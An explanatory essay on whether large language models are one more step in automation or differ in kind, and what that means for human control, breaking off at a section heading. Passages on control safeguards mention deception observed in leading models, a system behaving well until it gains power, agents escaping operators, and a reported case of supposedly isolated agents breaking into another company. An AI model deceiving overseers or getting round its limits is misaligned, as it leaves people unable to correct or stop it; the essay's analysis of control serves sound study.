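# Large language models as a step in system complexity, and what that means for human control

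## Complexity, control and the automation that came before

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models, as do newer programs that write software or operate a computer for a user. Some researchers see language models as the latest in a series of automated machines that goes back through autopilots and factory controllers to the steam engine, and they expect the lessons from those machines to carry over. Others think language models are fundamentally different from earlier machines because nobody wrote the rules by which they work. This disagreement matters in practice because people mostly kept earlier machines under control with methods suited to those machines, and it is unclear how many of those methods still apply.

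### Making and using a language model

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In a large language model, the input is text converted to a list of integers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the result is a probability for every token that could come next.

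At the start, the parameters are random and the probabilities are useless. Prediction training improves them by repeating the same steps many times. A training program takes a passage from a large collection of text, feeds the opening to the network, and looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually followed. The error is −ln *p*, which is about 4.6 if the network gave the right token a 1 in 100 chance and about 0.7 if it gave it a 1 in 2 chance. For every parameter, the program then computes whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. In symbols, a parameter θ becomes θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After enough text, the network predicts well, using parameter values that no person chose.

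The whole procedure fits in a single file of 200 lines of Python code, Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), which trains a small network of this type and then runs it. According to Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026), the training text is a list of 32,000 names, and the trained network makes up new ones. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency." That seems right about the algorithm, but a script that invents names behaves nothing like a chatbot. The difference comes from the size of the network, the training text, and a further round of training.

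That further round is post-training. A network trained only to predict text continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train the network on examples of good answers. Then they have it produce its own answers, have people or other programs score them, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's manner, its refusals, and what might be called its character come largely from this stage.

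In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed. A program feeds the model the text so far, called the context, then draws one token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The context can hold the deploying company's instructions, the user's request, documents and the model's own earlier output. The next token depends only on the context and the parameters. Mistral, a French AI company, lists a context of a million tokens for its model Mistral Large 4.

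A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent can also do things such as delete a file, because a second program carries out the model's requests on a computer. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair software that fails its tests. The model outputs a request, in an agreed format, to run the tests. The second program recognises the format, runs the tests and adds the result to the context. The model may then request an edit to a file, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop as c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t)). The new context depends on the old context, the action just taken and the resulting observation, and the model draws its next action from probabilities that depend on the context.

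Anyone who wants to control an agent can read the ordinary software its actions pass through, and can set limits or install a stop there. They also have to account for early mistakes, which stay in the context and affect everything that follows.

### Four measures of complexity

People mean different things when they call language models complex. The simplest measure is the number of parts, but a warehouse full of bolts has more parts than a gearbox, and most people would call the gearbox more complex because its parts interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow uses the term interactive complexity for cases where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. Another measure is the range of situations a system meets and actions it can take. Cyberneticians call this variety, which *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines as a measure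 of the number of possible states or actions. A system may also be called complex if nobody, even given time, can explain why it did what it did.

These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as they can with Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript programs, and the model Mistral Large 4. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, counted 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig in Bun, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. The whole program is larger, since about a fifth of Bun's code is in C++ and it also embeds several large libraries. Mistral describes Mistral Large 4 as having a trillion parameters, and anyone has been able to download its weights since the end of October 2026. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). Four of them, plus one that is always in use, work at each step of the calculation, so about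 52 billion parameters are active at a time.

Bun's handwritten code is some 2,700 times as long as Karpathy's script. This comparison understates the code behind Mistral Large 4 a little, because nobody runs that model from a 200-line file. Choosing among experts and handling images take extra code, and the examples that Mistral publishes with the model use eight graphics processors, which need a great deal of software to keep them busy. But a bare program that did the same arithmetic correctly and very slowly would probably still be short. If everything stored that affects the output is counted, the model is much larger than Bun, with nearly 1.9 million parameters for each line of Bun's Zig code.

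A language model's parameters are data, but they add to its complexity because they interact. The effect of changing one parameter on the output depends on the values of the others that are active with it. In a telephone directory, by contrast, the entries are independent, so changing one makes only one person's number wrong, and adding more does not make the directory complex.

So interaction matters more than the raw count, but ranking the systems by interaction is harder. One bug in Sumner's list shows how operations in Bun can interact. A program asks Bun to send a block of data over the network. Partway through, Bun runs a piece of the user's own code, which can release the memory that Bun is about to send. Each operation is fine alone, but combining them causes the bug. In Mistral Large 4, four experts out of 128 can combine in 10,668,000 ways, not counting the interactions inside each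 expert. All of these interactions reduce to the same few kinds of arithmetic, whereas those in Bun are of many kinds, each with its own rules. It is not obvious whether the number of interactions or their variety should count for more.

The model and Bun both face an endless range of inputs. The model takes text and images and, according to Mistral, handles more than 160 languages, while Bun has to run any JavaScript program anyone writes. They differ more in what counts as correct. No standard defines the right reply to a request for a letter of condolence, whereas a written standard defines what nearly every JavaScript program should do. Sumner could also check Bun against a test suite with a million assertions, each specifying a correct result.

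Language models differ most from conventional software in how hard their behavior is to explain. A person who spent ten seconds on each line could read all of Bun's Zig code in about 186 eight-hour days. Reading Mistral Large 4 at one second per parameter, without sleep, would take about 31,700 years, and the reader would learn nothing, because a single parameter has no meaning that a person could write down. Each entry in Sumner's bug list names a function and the sequence of events that leads to the fault, but a language model's wrong answer can't be traced to a faulty line.

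### What control requires

Complexity alone does not decide whether people can control a system. Air traffic is very complicated and mostly under control; a piano falling from a window is simple and is not. To control a system, people must be able to set what it does, notice when it departs from that, and correct or stop it. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, breaks this ability into four conditions, which she takes from a 1956 book by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby:

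1. The controller has a goal.
2. The controller has a means of acting on the system.
3. The controller is, or contains, a model of the system.
4. The controller can observe the system's state.

Leveson studies accidents in engineered systems and uses the list to find out what went wrong. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management and nuclear power, give nearly the same four items under different names: a preference function, controllability, a system model and observability.

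A thermostat meets all of these conditions. Its goal is the temperature on the dial. It acts by switching the furnace on and off, and it observes through a thermometer. Its model has only one or two variables, according to Leveson, and is essentially the rule that the room gets warmer while the furnace runs.

Even a model this small can work well if the observation is good. The thermostat has no variable for an open window, but when heat escapes, the thermometer drops, the furnace runs longer, and the room stays warm. If enough windows are open in January, the furnace can no longer keep up, and the means of acting has failed while the other three conditions still hold. If the thermometer is mounted above a radiator, that corner will stay at twenty degrees and the rest of the room will be cold. The worst case is a wrong model. If the switch is wired backwards, so that the furnace comes on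 when the room is too warm, the device will drive the temperature away from its goal until someone stops it.

A system may also have a supervisor, meaning a person or another system that watches the controller and can intervene. Leveson points out that a human supervisor needs a model of the automatic controller as well as a model of the thing it controls. For example, many people understand how a room warms up but misunderstand how the thermostat controls it. They turn the dial to thirty because they believe the room will warm up faster, which it will not do with an ordinary thermostat.

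The same kind of error contributed to a fatal crash in 1995, when the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart marked it with the letter R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The crew lacked an accurate model of the automation. Leveson lists half a dozen explanations, from the pilot's haste to the lack of an international standard for such labels, and thinks an investigator needs all of them.

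### From the governor to the agent

For most purposes, the history of automatic controllers starts with feedback regulators such as the governor of a steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve through a linkage. When it slows, they sink and open the valve. Operators used to adjust the valve by hand, which Hollnagel calls "hardly an exciting job". The governor kept the engine steadier and freed the operator's hands, and the operator gave up very little. Anyone who watched the mechanism for a minute could see how it worked.

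Operators next lost their physical closeness to the machine. Leveson, drawing on the work of Richard Cook, describes how much people standing next to a machine with mechanical controls used to learn from its vibration, sound and heat. In a locomotive's cab, even the flicker of a gauge needle showed that the valves were moving, the gauge was connected and the needle was not stuck. Electromechanical controls let people run a plant from a distance, and more of it at once, but designers now had to decide in advance what the operators would need to see. If they failed to foresee a situation, they probably also failed to provide the display for it. Leveson's example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the control panel showed the wrong position for a valve because the wiring detected only that power had reached the valve, not whether it had moved. The operators had a goal, a means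 of acting and a fair model of the plant, but their observation of its state was wrong.

Computers then added speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had named cybernetics, argued that people may understand a machine too late to control it. He was willing to grant the common reassurance of the time, that people can always understand what they have built, but only in principle and eventually. If a machine finishes its task before its operators have worked out what it is doing, their criticism is useless even if it is correct. He concluded that where people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be very sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In terms of the four conditions, observation and the means of acting come too late, so control depends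 entirely on the goal.

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had been one of Wiener's examples, replied in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that a person did not put in. He was well placed to know, having written a program that improved with practice. But his reply is about where a machine's behaviour originates, and it does not refute Wiener's point about timing, because a program can do exactly what its instructions dictate and still do it faster than anybody can check.

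Written software let a controller follow rules of any kind, and engineers could change the rules without touching the machinery. Leveson calls the drawback the "curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit how intricate a mechanism can be, but code has no such limit, so it is quite easy to write a program whose behaviour nobody can determine for all conditions. Engineers also found that installing a second copy, which guards against hardware failure, did not work for software. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer-based control system, every software problem in the flight tests came from the part that managed the duplication, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

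Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs, a problem he thought was worse than most programmers admitted. He observed that many people patch a large program over many years, the original programmers leave, and eventually no one can explain what the whole program does, though by then an organisation cannot do without it. He made an exception for programs based on an established scientific theory, because people can check the output against the theory. His warning bears on any claim that opacity is new with language models, since by his account ordinary software was already opaque half a century ago, even though people could read every line of it. Even so, a patient engineer can trace a single fault in such a program to its source, and Sumner's list of repaired bugs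 in Bun shows engineers doing this routinely.

A trained classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, such as spam or not spam, tumour or no tumour. Classifiers let operators automate tasks that nobody had managed to write rules for. But without a written rule, operators could no longer look up why an X-ray had landed in one category and not the other. The output was still narrow. When a classifier could only return "tumour" or "no tumour", a doctor or a conventional program had to decide what happened next.

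*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm done by machines that learn. Matthias reasons that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it. A learning machine acts on rules it has acquired from its surroundings, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict those rules, so neither has enough control to be held responsible. He traces the loss of control in stages. The author of a conventional program writes its rules in legible form. The designer of a neural network sets up the conditions for learning, and the network stores what it learns as numbers that nobody can read. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error after delivery will make errors in use as a normal part of how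 it works.

The obvious reply is that somebody chose to deploy a machine they could not predict, and can answer for that choice. The argument may also fit language models less well, because it is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, and the parameters of a released model such as Mistral Large 4 do not change as it runs. Its developers can test the same parameters that customers will use. But the context changes, and it can hold a million tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

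Language models again let people operate a machine without special training, something that had been getting harder since the days of the locomotive cab. People can tell the model what to do and read its reply in ordinary words. The main drawback is that the goal is harder to identify. A thermostat's goal is set with one dial, but a language model's behaviour depends on its prediction training, its post-training, the deploying company's instructions and the user's request. When these conflict, no single setting shows which will prevail. The output is also no longer narrow, since a model that can produce any text can produce any instruction to another program.

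Agents carry out those instructions. Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which the loop goes wrong. An agent may ignore the latest test result and repeat its earlier plan. It may also lose track of the original task and drift from it as error messages and intermediate results accumulate in a long context. A supervisor who no longer approves each action has to catch both failures from outside the loop.

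Sumner's account of Bun shows an example of that supervision going well. (He works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used, and the account is his own.) In May 2026 he had agents translate Bun from Zig into Rust, which he estimates would have taken a small team a year. It took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows. At the peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, while a person who spends ten seconds on each line can read six in that time. Sumner did not try to read it all. Other instances of Claude reviewed every change, under instructions to assume it was wrong, and the existing test suite determined whether the new program behaved like the old one. When he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced the code rather than the code itself. His working model, in Leveson's sense, was of the process, and he gave up the close knowledge of the code that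 he had as Bun's original author. It helped enormously that the goal was to reproduce an existing program, with a million assertions available to check the copy. Few tasks that people might give to an agent come with a comparable check.

Even so, the first full run went wrong in about two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the project and undid one another's work. One agent set aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then one discarded them. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid any version-control command except one that saves a specific file, then restarted the workflows.

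## The case that language models are one more step

Sumner is responsible for a program whose code he has mostly not read. Many people were in that position before anyone built a language model. A minister has not read all the files in her ministry, and no grocer could explain how everything on the shelves got there. People who regard language models as one more step in a long series start from the fact that societies already rely on systems no individual fully understands. Over a couple of centuries, societies have learned to live with those systems and, in part, to govern them.

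### Prices, categories and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, make the argument most directly in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a short article in *Science*. They class language models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people use what other people know. They think the usual question, whether the models are or will soon become intelligent agents, is the wrong one.

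Suppose a drought ruins part of the wheat harvest and flour now costs more. A baker a thousand miles away can use the price alone to decide whether to bake less, without hearing about the drought. The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices as summaries of economic relations that nobody could follow in full. A price is lossy, meaning it leaves out nearly everything and nobody can work back from it to the drought. Government statistics are lossy too. A census reduces a family to a few categories, and gross domestic product reduces a year of a country's work to one number.

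According to Farrell and colleagues, training similarly compresses an enormous body of writing into a set of parameters, from which the model can produce new text with many of the same patterns. In their example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues treat the chatbot's character as a storytelling device and name Hercules and Peter Rabbit among its predecessors.

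Two of the four authors, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, took the argument further in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They call such a summary a coarse-graining, a short description of a system that leaves out most detail but still predicts its behaviour. Even macaques have one, because each animal signals submission to those that would probably beat it in a fight. The pattern of signals gives the troop a rough ranking, so no macaque has to remember every fight. Societies of millions need something stronger. Following Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and public administration, Farrell and Shalizi see markets and bureaucracies as ways for people with limited attention to cope with a world too complicated for any one of them, and language models as the latest such way. In their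 view, the upheaval that science fiction calls the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

Their best example comes from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century Chicago traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order a grade without inspecting the grain. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, found that they could mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to pass at the higher grade. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the scheme looked so technical. People harmed by language models may find the harm as hard to explain, or harder, because what a model leaves out may not have a name.

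If language models are one more step, people already have some practice with the problem of controlling them. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to banks and stock markets with deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Farrell and colleagues add that these institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision, and came about only because people pushed for them over long periods.

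Farrell and colleagues also concede that an artificial system could in principle act in a changing world, revise its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and set itself new goals, as people and animals do. They think large models are not such systems and are no more agents than library card catalogues were, and that making the models larger will not change this. That view was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now. A language model that runs in a loop with tools acts on its surroundings, which a card catalogue cannot do. It also adjusts to test results, though only within its context, and its task still comes from someone else.

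### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on where people use language models than on what the models are. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which allows for very large effects. Their central distinction is between capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. Power depends heavily on what the environment lets the system do. A chess program can beat every person alive but has no power over anything beyond the board. A language model has little power if it can only chat with a user, and much more if it has the password to a company's bank account.

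People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly observes that Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate and has little to do with how well he reasons.

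Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear that more capable systems will gain more power and that people will then lose control of them. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can keep very capable systems from gaining power. So they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even a powerful system acts in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

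They complain that discussion of control concentrates on two extremes. Either developers train the model to behave well and then trust it, or a person approves every action, which wastes most of what automation saves and soon leads to approval without real checking. Engineers have many methods in between. A hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices illustrates how some of these methods would work and which of the four conditions of control each one mainly serves.

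| Method | For an agent that pays invoices | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | The company tries the agent on last year's invoices before using it, and repeats the test every few months | Observation |
| Monitoring | Staff get an alert when payments depart from the usual pattern | Observation |
| Automated judge | A second language model checks each payment before it goes out | Observation |
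| Escalation | The agent passes doubtful invoices to a person | Observation |
| Fail-safe | If the agent malfunctions, invoices stay unpaid | Means of acting |
| Circuit breaker | All payments stop once the day's total passes a limit | Means of acting |
| Least privilege | The agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot add one or open the payroll | Means of acting |
| Reversibility | The bank holds each payment for a day, so that someone can cancel it | Means of acting |

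Few of these safeguards are new. Regulators brought in circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor also list formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Verification works for the payment software or for code that an agent has written, but not for the language model itself, because nobody has a written specification for the model.

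Nothing in the table requires the company to know how the language model works. As with a thermostat, a crude model of the system can be enough to control it if the observation is good and the means of acting is strong. This seems the best part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. It weakens the complaint that language models are opaque, since a company can cap an agent's payments without understanding the model's parameters. But the cap doesn't stop the same agent from writing a misleading paragraph for the annual accounts.

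Controls also take time and money, so companies need a reason to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to provide most of that incentive, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Self-driving cars support their view. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. The market incentive was too weak there, partly because researchers still cannot agree on which harms the feeds cause, whereas everyone can see who crashed a car. The invoice agent is probably more like a self-driving car, because a wrong payment leaves a bank record, but the harms from an agent that drafts news or advice may be as hard to establish as those from social media.

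They call the risk of an AI system turning against its operators on a catastrophic scale speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For comparison, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, since no amount of measurement now would remove the uncertainty. They doubt that an AI system would turn on its operators in this way mainly because of how organisations adopt machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owners would shut it down, and it would never be given a more important job.

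This works only if how a system behaves in small matters is a good guide to how it will behave in large ones. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem and acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think defenders have the advantage, because defenders can use AI to detect it and can examine the inside of the system. How much that examination can reveal is disputed.

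### The bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence is in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, and concerns programs that find security flaws in other programs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program into each part of its code. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them free. They still became a standard part of defence. Defenders funded much of the tools' development and had better access to the systems being tested, so they could often find and fix a flaw before an attacker used it.

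Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that getting computer security to this point was painful. Early worms spread between computers and did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect some of this to happen again with AI.

The fuzzing example is about misuse and bears only indirectly on loss of control. A fuzzer runs on whatever software its user chooses, so the history of fuzzers is a poor guide to whether operators would notice an agent departing from its task, or could stop it in time. The example is still relevant because a well-defended network resists an intruder whether a criminal sent it or nobody did. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they say that defences against misuse will also protect against misaligned AI.

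### Where the comparison is weak

Markets and bureaucracies consist of people, and people can refuse. A clerk can decline to sign an order, leak it, or carry it out so slowly that it has no effect. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose some fidelity at every level of a company. He thought executives would soon command up to millions of AI agents that would obey without question. Even obedient people slow things down. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, employers who turned away qualified women and minority applicants used to have to reject them one at a time, while software can reject them in bulk.

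Farrell and Shalizi doubt that agents would give leaders the control Ball describes. Officials don't only carry out orders; they also make trade-offs that no calculation can settle. The War Production Board, which directed American industry in the Second World War, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones in this way. Officials would also learn to manipulate the agents. Provincial officials in China already massage the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and they could doctor the documents that a language model summarises.

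These are good reasons to expect that leaders will get less than they hope for, but they do not make up for the loss of the clerk, because a system that carries out a bad order poorly has still not refused it. Language models do decline some requests, but the same post-training shapes every copy's refusals, while each clerk has his own conscience.

Clerks are also better with odd cases, and Farrell and Shalizi cite work by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on this. An official who meets a case the policy wasn't written for reconsiders what the policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned, possibly with great confidence. Engineers use escalation as a substitute for this reconsideration, but it works only if the agent recognises the case as odd.

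Institutions also take a long time to copy. A ministry that wants a hundred more inspectors must spend months hiring and training them, during which somebody may notice that the training is wrong. A company with enough computers can start a hundred more copies of an agent in minutes, all with the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people take a long time to make real use of software, however quickly it becomes available. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in the productivity figures because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories around it, and they expect AI to take decades too.

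That argument covers useful work inside organisations but not attackers, who can do harm without any slow process of adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026. Presumably it does not cover an agent that has escaped its operators either. Kapoor and Narayanan have a better answer on shared flaws. They compare reliance on a single model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which gave worms a vast number of similar machines to infect, so they favour many competing models.

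Control over markets and bureaucracies has a poor record, and much of the evidence comes from people who compare language models to them. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. The leadership had a goal and overwhelming power to act, but its information about the harvest was false.

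Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be less amenable to control than its critics fear and its supporters hope. One reason is that nobody can tell which information the models filter out, so nobody can compensate for the loss. A person can therefore accept that language models are one more step and still expect to control them badly. Narayanan and Kapoor are far more confident, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI without alignment does not even seem particularly hard. The two pairs differ partly because Farrell and Shalizi ask whether leaders can steer a whole organisation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's methods mostly keep a single system within limits, which is easier.

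### Risks that nobody has thought of

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI he has seen, but asks what happens if it is wrong. Part of his worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of this by 2028 at 60 per cent. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he also objects that new risks appear along with AI's new abilities and that even the developers do not know what those risks are. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government measures, including limits on what companies may release.

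Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits would not hold. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

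They had already written in their 2025 guide that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects. Hardly anyone foresaw what cars or social media would do to society, and chatbots have surprised most observers too. For unknown risks, they therefore prefer defences that do not depend on prediction. They add that many limits on an AI system's power, such as a bank's limit on payments, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

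This answers much of the objection. Least privilege is most useful when nobody knows what an agent might do. But someone has to decide which permissions are harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show how easily people misjudge such things. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in longer ones. The company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. The program looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

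Limits outside the system are also weak because, for an agent that works on computers, most of them are software, and software has flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that language models have brought real improvements in finding such flaws. A more capable agent may therefore get past its limits more easily, in which case capability and power are less separate than their argument requires. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that defenders use the same tools to find the flaws first, but they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that currently lack the capacity to do so.

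## The case that language models differ in kind

A cap on payments works the same way whether the agent making them is a language model or a hand-written program. But if the agent keeps paying the wrong supplier, the company using it will also want to correct the agent itself. A language model has no faulty rule for an engineer to find and change, because its behaviour comes from training and not from rules that somebody wrote. Researchers who think language models differ in kind from earlier machines base most of their case on this.

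### Trained rather than written

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that nobody can explain what a language model does in the way they can explain ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, because a person programmed it to. Nobody can give that sort of explanation when a language model summarises a financial document and uses one word instead of another. Amodei repeats a saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are grown more than they are built. Their developers are like a gardener who chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

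Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. His own first footnote makes that harder to accept, because it lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Farrell and colleagues would add language models to that list, next to economies. Still, most of the things on it are natural, not products sold with promises about how they will behave. Among technologies, the nearest precedent is probably Weizenbaum's repeatedly patched programs, but an engineer could at least trace a single fault in one of those.

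Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same premise. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that scientists don't necessarily understand AI just because they built it. Researchers write normal, readable code, but that code only adjusts the model's parameters, through a process called gradient descent, and the AI is the numbers that result. Karpathy's 200-line script supports their point, since a reader can understand every line and still have no idea why the trained network makes up one name more often than another.

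Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue also contained numbers, and running it produced many more. But according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, its engineers could have said exactly what each number meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. The difference therefore depends on whether a person put the numbers there for a reason.

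*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) surveys views that Bowman took to be widely shared among the researchers developing the models in early 2023. According to the survey, developers had no reliable technique for steering a model. Post-training could not guarantee that a model would behave well in every plausible situation, or even that it would try to. Specific abilities also tended to appear unpredictably. The survey is old for this field, and even then Bowman reported some evidence in the other direction. Larger models often learned the intended lesson more easily, and developers could give a model a persona and values "more or less of their choosing". Bowman's complaint was that developers lacked guarantees, but they can still have a good deal of influence over a model without them.

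### Four differences

"Trained, not written" covers four claims. No specification states what a language model should do in each case. Nobody can change one part of the model alone. Its inputs and tasks are open-ended. One base model underlies many products, which share its faults. These claims differ in strength, and one has little to do with training.

Developers write down goals for their models, but these goals fall far short of a full specification. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery, for example, and Bowman describes a method that trains a model from a written list of principles. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her plan for a café. A document that discourages flattery does not settle whether the plan is good or how much encouragement a nervous beginner should get, so a tester has to judge the chatbot's reply and cannot look up the correct one. According to Bowman, when developers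 train on people's ratings, the values themselves never become entirely explicit and exist only as many small pieces of feedback.

Engineers divide conventional software into modules, so they can change how a program calculates tax without changing how it prints addresses. A language model has no separate module for tax, and many of the same parameters affect its answers on tax, poetry and chest pain, so training that corrects one kind of answer can shift the others. Written instructions can also affect unrelated answers. For about 24 hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about the weather and other unrelated topics. Ethan Zuckerman's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025) reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspects an engineer wrote an instruction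 for questions about South Africa but applied it to every question. Her evidence was partly Grok's own account of its instructions, which it may have made up. If she is right, the fault was in a few lines of English that anyone at xAI could edit, so people still write some of what shapes a chatbot directly, as they do with conventional software.

Bun and language models both accept an open range of inputs, but only Bun has a written standard to meet. Testers cannot list a language model's tasks in advance, because users invent them. They cannot be sure of the results even on the tasks they do test, because, as Bowman notes, a model will often fail at something and then succeed when the user rewords the request.

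*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford. It coined the term foundation model for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report argues that every product built on such a model inherits its defects as well as its improvements. By 2021 almost all the leading language systems derived from a handful of foundation models. Google search, with four billion users, relied partly on one of them, BERT.

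Suppose a hundred employers screen applicants with tools adapted from one base model. If that model misreads an applicant's CV, all hundred employers may reject the applicant, whereas a hundred separate readers would have made different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested for this effect and found that sharing training data appeared to make systems fail the same people. That finding concerns shared data rather than a shared model, so it makes the worry about base models plausible but does not prove it.

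Reliance on a shared base may be serious, but it is the weakest of the four as evidence of a difference in kind, because Windows was also a shared base and people wrote it. Training does make a fault harder to repair than it is in a written component, where the supplier can often patch one fault and leave everything else alone.

### Correcting a payroll program and correcting GPT-4o

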